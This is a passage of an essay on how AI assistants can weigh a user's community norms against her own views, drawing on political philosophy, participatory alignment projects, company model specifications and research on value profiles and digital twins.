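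In *The Claims of Culture* (2002), Seyla Benhabib sets three conditions for accommodating a group's rules. Membership must not give people fewer rights than the majority, people must be able to decide for themselves whether they belong, and they must be free to leave, even if they lose some privileges by doing so. She developed these conditions for states and legal systems, but they translate fairly easily into requirements for an assistant.

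Equal standing means that the woman should get help as good as anyone outside the community would get, and the same help as a man who marries out. Real groups do not always treat men and women who marry out equally. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court declined to overturn a tribal rule that denied membership to the children of women who married outside the tribe, but not to the children of men who did.

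Self-identification means the assistant should apply the community's standards only if she wants it to. She may want them for a question about fasting but not for one about her engagement. Freedom to leave means she can turn the description off, or use another chatbot, without anyone telling her family. Okin argued in 2002 that a formal right to leave often does little for girls and women, who may have less schooling and less money of their own, and may have learned early that they have nowhere else to go. Switching chatbots is much easier than leaving a community, unless the association's assistant is the only good one in her language.

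Together, these arguments support helping her plan the conversation. The assistant can mention that many members disapprove, ask how her parents have reacted to similar news and, if she seems afraid of them, ask about her safety. It has no good reason to urge her to end the engagement.

Someone could object that this just replaces the community's values with liberal ones. It does rest on the moral view that an adult's own decision about marriage should carry more weight than her community's, and a family that sees marriage as a joint decision may reject that view. Chandran Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), would tolerate even illiberal groups as long as their members can leave. On his approach, the association could run whatever assistant it liked. The disagreement then depends largely on whether members can realistically leave. The case for helping her is also stronger for an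 assistant than for a state, because the assistant would not forbid the community anything, and her parents and religious leaders could still tell her what they think.

### Who may write the description

Whoever writes the description decides which members' views the assistant receives. Outside researchers can interview people whom the group's leaders would not choose, and they have less to gain from presenting the group as united. But they do not have to live with the result, and because they pick the questions, they can miss opinions that members already hold, as reporters did for years by not asking the French wives about polygamy.

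A ministry can say what the law or the school curriculum is, but it is a less reliable source on what people value, since a government may prefer to leave out its critics. The Hungarian party in Cluj shows that even a party with its group's votes can misjudge what members want. The question of who can speak for a group's values is becoming more pressing because governments are asking for localised AI systems. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot with Estonia, in which a version of ChatGPT for students incorporates local curricula and teaching approaches. The document also lists "reflecting cultural norms and values" among the aims of localisation, though norms and values, unlike a curriculum, usually have no official author.

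Members have the best claim to describe themselves, but somebody has to choose which members, and those who volunteer may be unusual. Consent is also harder to get than it seems. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai tribe, who understood that it was for research on diabetes. Scientists later also used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration. The university settled with the tribe in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the samples. Similarly, someone who answered a values survey in 2018 did not agree to let a chatbot use her answers to advise her neighbours.

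Her individual consent would not be enough anyway, because the description also affects members nobody interviewed. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, therefore give indigenous peoples collective authority over data about them. But a person or council has to exercise that authority, and could use it to block a description that mentions dissenters. One way to limit this risk is to let the council correct or add to the description, but not delete what a minority of members said about themselves.

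### Letting people choose the rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked the public to help choose rules for a chatbot in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults voted on proposed rules and could add their own on Polis, a platform that groups people by how they vote. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with support across the opinion groups into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model.

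About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The organisers trained one model on each constitution. The models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions. This is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It does not show that the model would handle the engaged woman's request better, because rules that win support across opinion groups tend to avoid the questions that divide people.

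For *STELA* (2024), Bergman and colleagues held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. They asked participants to evaluate sample dialogues and derived rules from their comments. In *CALMA* (2025), Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell point out that the STELA researchers had chosen both the dialogues and the themes. The CALMA method is meant to let participants choose the terms on which they judge a model. It uses grounded theory, an approach from sociology in which researchers draw categories from the data instead of fixing them beforehand.

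*CALMA* has four stages, which the pilot tested on a history assistant for high-school students. Participants first learned the method through examples from an unrelated subject, so that the researchers would not suggest answers to them. They then talked with the model about whatever they liked. A group of American students at MIT asked about topics such as the assassination of Malcolm X, and a group of professionals from India about topics such as colonial rule and Kashmir. Next, participants labelled the values they saw in the replies and grouped similar labels. Finally, each group met to agree on a list of defined terms.

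The labels varied widely. MIT participants described one passage about Thanksgiving as anything from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased". Both groups often used the word "bias", but the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the Americans were more concerned with racial and cultural framing. A researcher who only counted labels would have greatly overestimated how much the groups agreed.

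The MIT group ended up with six terms and the Indian group with 11. Both lists included sources, empathy and the difficulty of the text. The Indian group also wanted replies that are not too prescriptive, and proposed a term for the school of thought behind a reply, so that teachers could show students different interpretations. Soni and colleagues conclude that the method uncovered priorities missing from standard tests. That seems fair for schools of thought, but less so for completeness or citations, which developers already care about.

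The pilot cannot show how Americans and Indians differ. Six people attended the MIT group's final discussion in person, while 12 attended the Indian group's online and lost time to technical problems. Soni and colleagues warn against treating either list as a community's preferences.

| Project | Participants | Result | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 adults in the United States | A constitution and a model trained on it | People in other countries, and principles that divided the participants |
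| *STELA* | Members of four underrepresented groups in the United States | Rules for a chatbot | People in other countries, and themes the researchers had not chosen |
| *CALMA* | 11 MIT students and 15 professionals from India | Terms for judging a history assistant, but no retrained model | The students and teachers who would use it, people who do not speak English, and enough women |

People who are unfamiliar with AI may also contribute less to such processes, as Raman (2024) argues in *Empowering Community-Driven Determination of Values for Language Models*, the thesis in which *CALMA* began. The pilot offers some support for this, because participants at first used labels like "summary" and "introduction" and moved on to values only after the researchers improved the training. But more training also gives the researchers more opportunities to influence the answers.

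*CALMA* hardly addresses the step from description to prescription, because it asks people what to measure and not which score is right. For example, the MIT group agreed that geographic scope matters, but its definition leaves open whether the model should give only locally relevant information or a wider view. One participant objected to separating what to measure from how to score it, saying "I found it difficult to depoliticize this process for myself". The engaged woman and her parents could probably agree that an assistant should be judged on how it treats family loyalty, but they would disagree about which treatment is good.

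### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

Companies have to answer such questions for every user at once. OpenAI publishes its answers in the Model Spec, whose current version dates from 29 October 2026. It has used some public input, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute several of the September 2025 changes to a process called Collective Alignment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand human values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version adds defaults on following relevant social norms and on supporting human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. These two defaults could conflict in the case of the engaged woman.

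The Spec is stricter about assumptions. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should keep what a user said separate from what it inferred, and should not use information merely because it is available or treat a single request as a lasting preference. If something is unclear or sensitive, the model should state its assumption or ask. Inferred preferences may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The passage is about individuals, but it applies equally to guesses based on a user's community.

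OpenAI also limits how far a model may adapt. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranked fixed rules first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, the developer and the user, and finally guidelines that context alone is enough to override. In ChatGPT and its other consumer products, personalisation and localisation may not override anything above the guidelines, except to comply with the law. This is one of OpenAI's "red-line" principles, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged in the new version. In February 2026, OpenAI added that localisation may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the reply has to indicate what kind of information is missing and why.

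The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgment than on rules. It asks Claude to help people on their own terms, respect their right to make decisions about their own lives, and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. It also cautions against unfounded assumptions about a user's age. A business that builds on Claude may restrict what Claude helps with, but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should also tell users when it cannot help with something, so they can look elsewhere.

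These rules protect the engaged woman unevenly. Under Anthropic's, the association could probably stop its assistant from discussing marriage outside the faith, but she would learn that she has to ask somewhere else. In the 2025 version of its Spec, OpenAI encouraged outside developers to follow the limits on personalisation but did not require it. It gave developers broad latitude because it expected those with overly restrictive rules to lose out in an open market. This reasoning is much like Kukathas's argument from the freedom to leave, and it has the same weakness if she has no good alternative in her language. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases, and her case may well be a hard one.

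A published rule is also weak evidence of what a model does. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its models do not yet fully follow it. Under one new rule, a model should answer questions about its use of context completely and correctly, and KIberblick suggests checking this by asking the model why it personalised an answer. But Kantharuban and colleagues found models' answers to a similar question unreliable, so it would be more informative to send the woman's request with and without the association's survey in the prompt and compare the advice.

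## Methods that keep differences between members

The only information the association's assistant has about the engaged woman's community is that 80% of its members disapprove of marriages like hers. A developer can give a model more to work from than a single figure or a description of a typical member, but doing so requires survey work, takes the user's time or reduces her privacy.

### Reporting the spread

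The simplest change is to put the whole distribution of views in the prompt. If the prompt includes the Taiwanese figures on caring for an ill parent, for example, the assistant can mention the minority who reject the duty as well as the majority who accept it.

*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) found that opinion is often divided within countries. In 56.8% of the question–country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues' collection of Pew and World Values Survey questions, no option drew more than 60% of the answers. That threshold makes countries look more divided than they are, because it counts neighbouring options separately. In Taiwan, 53% agree with the duty to parents and 21% agree strongly, so the question would count as divided even though 74% are on the same side. Existing methods often concentrated their forecasts on one option even where opinion was divided, including in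 one case where the most popular answer had only 30%. The paper's own method models several perspectives within each demographic group, and its forecasts for divided questions came closer to the real distributions.

Some of the problem comes from instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Sorensen found that current versions make models worse at matching the distribution of human answers. An alternative called Spectrum Tuning uses more than 40 datasets in which a model infers from examples what range of answers to produce. It improved both the range of answers and how well models followed instructions.

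More spread is not always better. Wu and Bodhwani note that a narrow distribution is right where people agree, and that the target is itself an estimate. In a sample of 100 people, a true share of 13% could easily come out as 7% or 19%.

There is some evidence that showing the spread within a group changes what readers think of it. Holder and Xiong (2022), in *Dispersion vs Disparity*, showed 329 people a chart of waiting staff's wages in four groups. Some saw bars for the group averages, while others saw the averages and a dot for every worker. People who saw only bars agreed more, by 7 points on a 100-point scale, with explanations such as "Group A likely works harder than Group D". Nightingale's *Divisive Dataviz* describes a similar result for election maps. Readers who saw states coloured only red or blue overestimated the winners' margins, compared with readers who saw graded colours.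 Both studies used charts, so a sentence in a chatbot's answer could have a smaller effect.

A developer needs a survey of the right group on the right question to produce a distribution of answers. The distribution leaves out dissenters' reasons, which the developer would have to collect in interviews, and the assistant cannot infer from it whether a particular user is a dissenter.

### Describing the person

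A value profile is a short description of what one person cares about. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write such profiles from people's earlier ratings, such as how toxic they found some chatbot replies. A second model then predicted each person's other ratings from their profile.

One study compared profiles with demographic labels by measuring how much each improved a model's predictions of people's ratings. The model's loss is high when it gives low probability to the rating the person actually chose. If the loss is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.80 with their earlier ratings and 0.86 with the profile, the profile has kept 0.14/0.20, or 70%, of the useful information in those ratings. In the four largest datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70%. Demographic labels usually added little,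 even when the model received all of them at once. But in a set of American opinion polls, party affiliation was highly predictive and demographics beat the profiles. Giving the model both profiles and demographics generally worked best.

People also fell into a few types. For the toxicity ratings, sorting raters into two groups by profile preserved 60% of the useful information. One group was highly tolerant of offensive language and the other was sensitive to potential harm. When raters were split into four groups, demographic groups were spread almost evenly among them. For the opinion polls, the groups largely matched the split between liberals and conservatives, although the profiles were written without demographic data.

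A user can read and correct a profile, unlike a guess hidden inside a model. But an inferred profile is still a guess. Sorensen and colleagues point out that several different values could explain the same ratings, and that the model may pick one arbitrarily.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, avoided that guess by asking people directly. Their 959 American participants answered a 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 of Schwartz's values. The score u for each value is relative to the person's own average, so it is negative for values she ranks low. For each request, a language model rates how relevant each value is, with r equal to 0, 0.5 or 1. The method then selects the two values with the highest product,

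s = u × r.

Suppose the eldest child scores +1.2 on pleasure, +0.9 on independence, +0.6 on caring for those close to her and −0.4 on tradition. Pleasure is unrelated to her question, so it gets a relevance of 0, while the other values get 1. The prompt includes instructions to emphasise independence and caring, and to give tradition less weight.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this on invented dilemmas, using 152 of the profiles. The match in the table is the correlation between the user's ranking of the relevant values and the ranking in the reply, as another AI model judged it.

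| What Llama-3.1-8B had to work with | Match with the user | Quality of reasoning (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values only | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values, plus training for each value | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic labels did almost nothing, and a few relevant values worked better than all 19. The researchers tested only the first four conditions on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and their order was the same. However, the researchers had picked profiles that differed as much as possible, and labels may work better for more typical people. Everyone was American, so they could not test how a profile compares with a country's name. Human readers noticed a much smaller change than the correlations suggest. On a six-point scale, they rated the selected values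 only 0.19 points more prominent than in replies written without a profile.

The gains were also uneven. Users who put power or achievement first got a poorer match than those who put care for others first, probably because the model's default replies already lean toward care.

A developer can also use a profile to choose between finished answers, without changing how the model writes them. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model score each candidate answer on attributes such as care, fairness and loyalty, then picked the one closest to the user's target scores. The scores make the choice easy to inspect, but the method can only give advice that appears in at least one of the candidates.

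### What interviews add

In the best-known attempt to describe individuals in depth, Park and colleagues reported in 2024 that models given transcripts of two-hour interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own two weeks later. The team has since rerun the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The current version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), covers 1,052 American adults, whom an AI voice interviewer asked about their lives and opinions. The table shows how often each source gave the person's actual answer to General Social Survey questions.

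| Source of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

A figure like 85% is less impressive than it sounds because, as the second row shows, giving everyone the most common answer already achieves 75% of people's own consistency (59.3/79.5). Demographic traits add only about one percentage point to that, while interviews and surveys together add 13.5. Together, they also reduce flattening within the sample, raising the spread of the model's answers to 87% of the human spread, compared with 70% with demographics.

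Other researchers have found much smaller benefits. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins", models of particular people, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They gave the people and their twins 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and luxury goods. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, against 0.746 for models that had only demographic traits. The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with people's answers, against 0.145 for the demographic models.

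Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared such models with a rule that predicts the average answer for everyone. The rule was more accurate in all four of their datasets, including the one from Peng's team. They then used data from people who had answered the same questions twice to split up the variation around each question's average:

- 6.4% was a person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others.
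- 54.8% was a stable view specific to the question.
- 38.8% was noise that changed between the two occasions.

The model recovered only about a tenth of the question-specific part, whereas a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

The two sets of findings may differ because a description helps mainly with the subjects it covers. Park's team removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but the interviews still contained explicit answers to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring answers to about four in ten. The digital twins were often asked about subjects that their 500 answers did not cover. The models also differed, so this is probably only part of the explanation.

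Interviews are expensive. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. A shorter interview might be enough, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when they randomly deleted 80% of each transcript. For the eldest child, though, five minutes of questions about her parents would probably be more useful than a two-hour interview about her life.

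### The group as a starting guess

An assistant can begin with the group's average and move away from it as the user reveals more about herself. Suppose her real view on some question is θ. Views in her group have mean μ and variance w. Each answer she gives is θ plus a random error with variance s, and the average of her n answers is ȳ. The assistant estimates her view as

kμ + (1 − k)ȳ,

where k is the weight on the group mean. The squared distance between μ and θ is w on average, and the squared distance between ȳ and θ is s/n. If the two errors are independent, the expected squared error of the estimate is

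k²w + (1 − k)²s/n.

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best weight:

k = s / (s + n·w)

Before the user answers anything, the weight on the group is 1. If s = w, it falls to 1/2 after one answer and to 1/5 after four. The Taiwanese mean on the duty to parents is 3.81. If a user gives one answer of 2 ("disagree"), the estimate is 2.9. If the user gives four answers that average 2, it is about 2.4.

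The assistant should give the group more weight when its members are alike. If w is a quarter of s, the group's weight is 4/5 after one answer and 1/2 after four. An unexpected answer from a member of a nearly unanimous group is more likely to be a slip, so the assistant should check it before relying on it. A clear statement, such as the woman's message that she is engaged, contains little noise, so s and the group's weight are both close to zero.

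The formula can mislead in several ways. The assistant may have assigned her to the wrong group, for instance by guessing from her name. If the mean it uses is off by b, the average squared distance to her view grows from w to w + b², and the best weight becomes

k = s / (s + n(w + b²)).

If s = w and the estimated group mean is off by two standard deviations, that mean should get a weight of 1/6 after one answer, but an assistant that treats its estimate as correct will give it 1/2.

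Answers to other questions are also much less informative than the formula suggests. In the data that Ahn and colleagues analysed, one answer to the same question would leave a weight of 0.39 on the average (38.8/100). An answer to an unrelated question gives information only about the person's general tendency, so w is 6.4 and everything else counts as noise. After ten such answers the weight is still 0.59, and even a perfect estimate of that tendency would leave most of the person's view on the target question unknown. An assistant that has chatted with someone about spreadsheets for months may have almost no information about what that person thinks they owe their parents.

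The formula also assumes independent errors, so four answers to the same leading question do not count as four independent answers. If a group has two camps, at 1 and 5 on the scale, a weighted average can be 3, a position nobody holds. In that case, the assistant should estimate the probability that the person belongs to each camp.

Although language models do not calculate these weights when they write advice, a developer can use the formula to check whether a model's advice changes far enough, and in the right direction, when a user says something about herself. Moving away from the group is not enough, because Zhong and colleagues found that conversations made a model's answers less typical of the group without making them more like the user's.

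### Learning norms from encounters

In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) tested whether a model can learn a country's norms as newcomers often do, by watching how people react. They wrote 1,264 scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each, a learner model tries to get something from a local character, played by a larger model. The character refuses unless the learner follows a norm that nobody has explained to it. Afterwards the larger model scores the learner from −1 (broke the norm) to 1 (complied).

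The learner went through 50 scenarios per country, three times each. In one memory design, it updated its notes on the character's beliefs and desires after every turn. In the other, it wrote down general norms after each encounter, using the transcript and score. Before a new encounter, it received notes from the two most similar earlier ones. The table shows average scores for three of the six small models.

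| Model | No memory | Notes after every turn | Notes after every encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Llama3-8B | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

Taking notes after every encounter worked best for all six models. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent updates amplify noise, for example when a learner bases a rule on one ambiguous remark. Scores were highest for New Zealand and lowest for China and Japan, but memory helped there too. Gemma4-E4B's score for Japan rose from −0.05 to 0.23.

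Some of the gain comes from repetition, because one of the two sets of notes always came from an earlier attempt at the same scenario. In new scenarios, the notes raised scores by only 0.12 for Gemma4-E4B and 0.06 for Qwen3-8B. In 15 scenarios with invented norms, such as paying respect to children in all situations, Gemma4-E4B's score rose from −0.42 to −0.03, which is some evidence that the learner can pick up norms it could not have known from training.

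The experiment does not show that a model can learn how members of a group differ. Each character follows a norm recorded for a whole country, so the model only relearns what a norm base would already contain. The same memory could preserve differences if a developer stored the notes by person. Storing them by country could increase stereotyping, because the model would apply one user's dislike of direct criticism to everyone from her country. Real users also do not score each conversation, so a model would have to infer approval from their replies, which can be misleading because people are often polite about bad advice.

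### Asking, and what it costs

An assistant can learn more from one question on the right subject than from a long profile. For example, it could ask an eldest child who is deciding whether to stay, "Do you feel you ought to stay, or are you mainly worried about what your family will say?" A question is usually worth asking if the answer would change the advice, as hers would here.

Whether to ask users about their values also depends on how long the question takes. Suppose the advice that suits most members would be wrong for 25% of users, and that a 20-second question would always reveal which advice is right. Asking is worth it if bad advice wastes more than 80 seconds of a user's time (20/0.25). In a group where only 2% differ, the threshold is about 17 minutes. Bad advice about emigrating is far above both thresholds, while a bad restaurant recommendation may not be. Most requests need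 no question about values. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a conflict between values in 25% of requests for personal advice.

People whose views differ from the model's default have to describe themselves again in every conversation, a burden that people close to the default avoid. Storing their answers spares them this but creates a privacy problem, because a value profile can reveal a person's religion or politics. It can also help someone manipulate them, since arguments that fit a person's priorities are probably more persuasive. Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore treat informed consent that a user can withdraw as a precondition. Storing only a person's broad type would reveal less, and for the toxicity ratings and opinion polls, eight types predicted people's answers about as well as individual profiles did.

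Personal profiles can also lead a model to flatter users. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's match score rises as a reply echoes the user's priorities, whether or not that helps her. In the earlier example, the assistant would give tradition less weight because the eldest child does, so it might say little about how her parents see the decision, which she needs to understand before she talks to them. A developer could use the profile to decide which goals the advice should serve, and still tell the model to include the best consideration against what she seems to want. This would also help limit sycophancy, which Zhao and colleagues found can change when a model is trained on a group's opinions.

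Finally, a description of one person leaves out what a community has in common. The eldest child's values don't include which relatives expect a say, what care is available near her parents or how families usually divide the costs. Norms also affect people who reject them, because others enforce them. A model with a complete description of her but no information about her community would give poor advice on how to get what she wants.

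### Deciding when to use a group description

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) advises researchers to match a simulated person to what the task requires and to decide before testing what evidence they need. Developers can do the same with group descriptions.

1. Decide whether the answer is about a group or for one person. For a survey forecast or a question about customs, use the description, with its date, source and spread.
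2. If the answer is for one person, use the description only if she has named the group or asked for its standards. Do not rely on a membership the model has guessed.
3. Check how divided the group is on this exact question. If nobody has measured that, present the norm as something some members expect.
4. Once the user has stated her own view, base the advice on it. Keep the group's figures for predicting how other people may react.
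5. If she has not stated a view and bad advice would cost her much more than a question, ask.
6. Before release, write down which results would count as failure, then test the assistant with and without the description, including on users who disagree with their group. Remove the description if it does not improve the advice.

A newcomer who wants to know when to open a farewell gift in a German office needs only the first step. The eldest child has mentioned Taiwan but hasn't said what she thinks she owes her parents, so the assistant should go as far as the fifth step and ask her.
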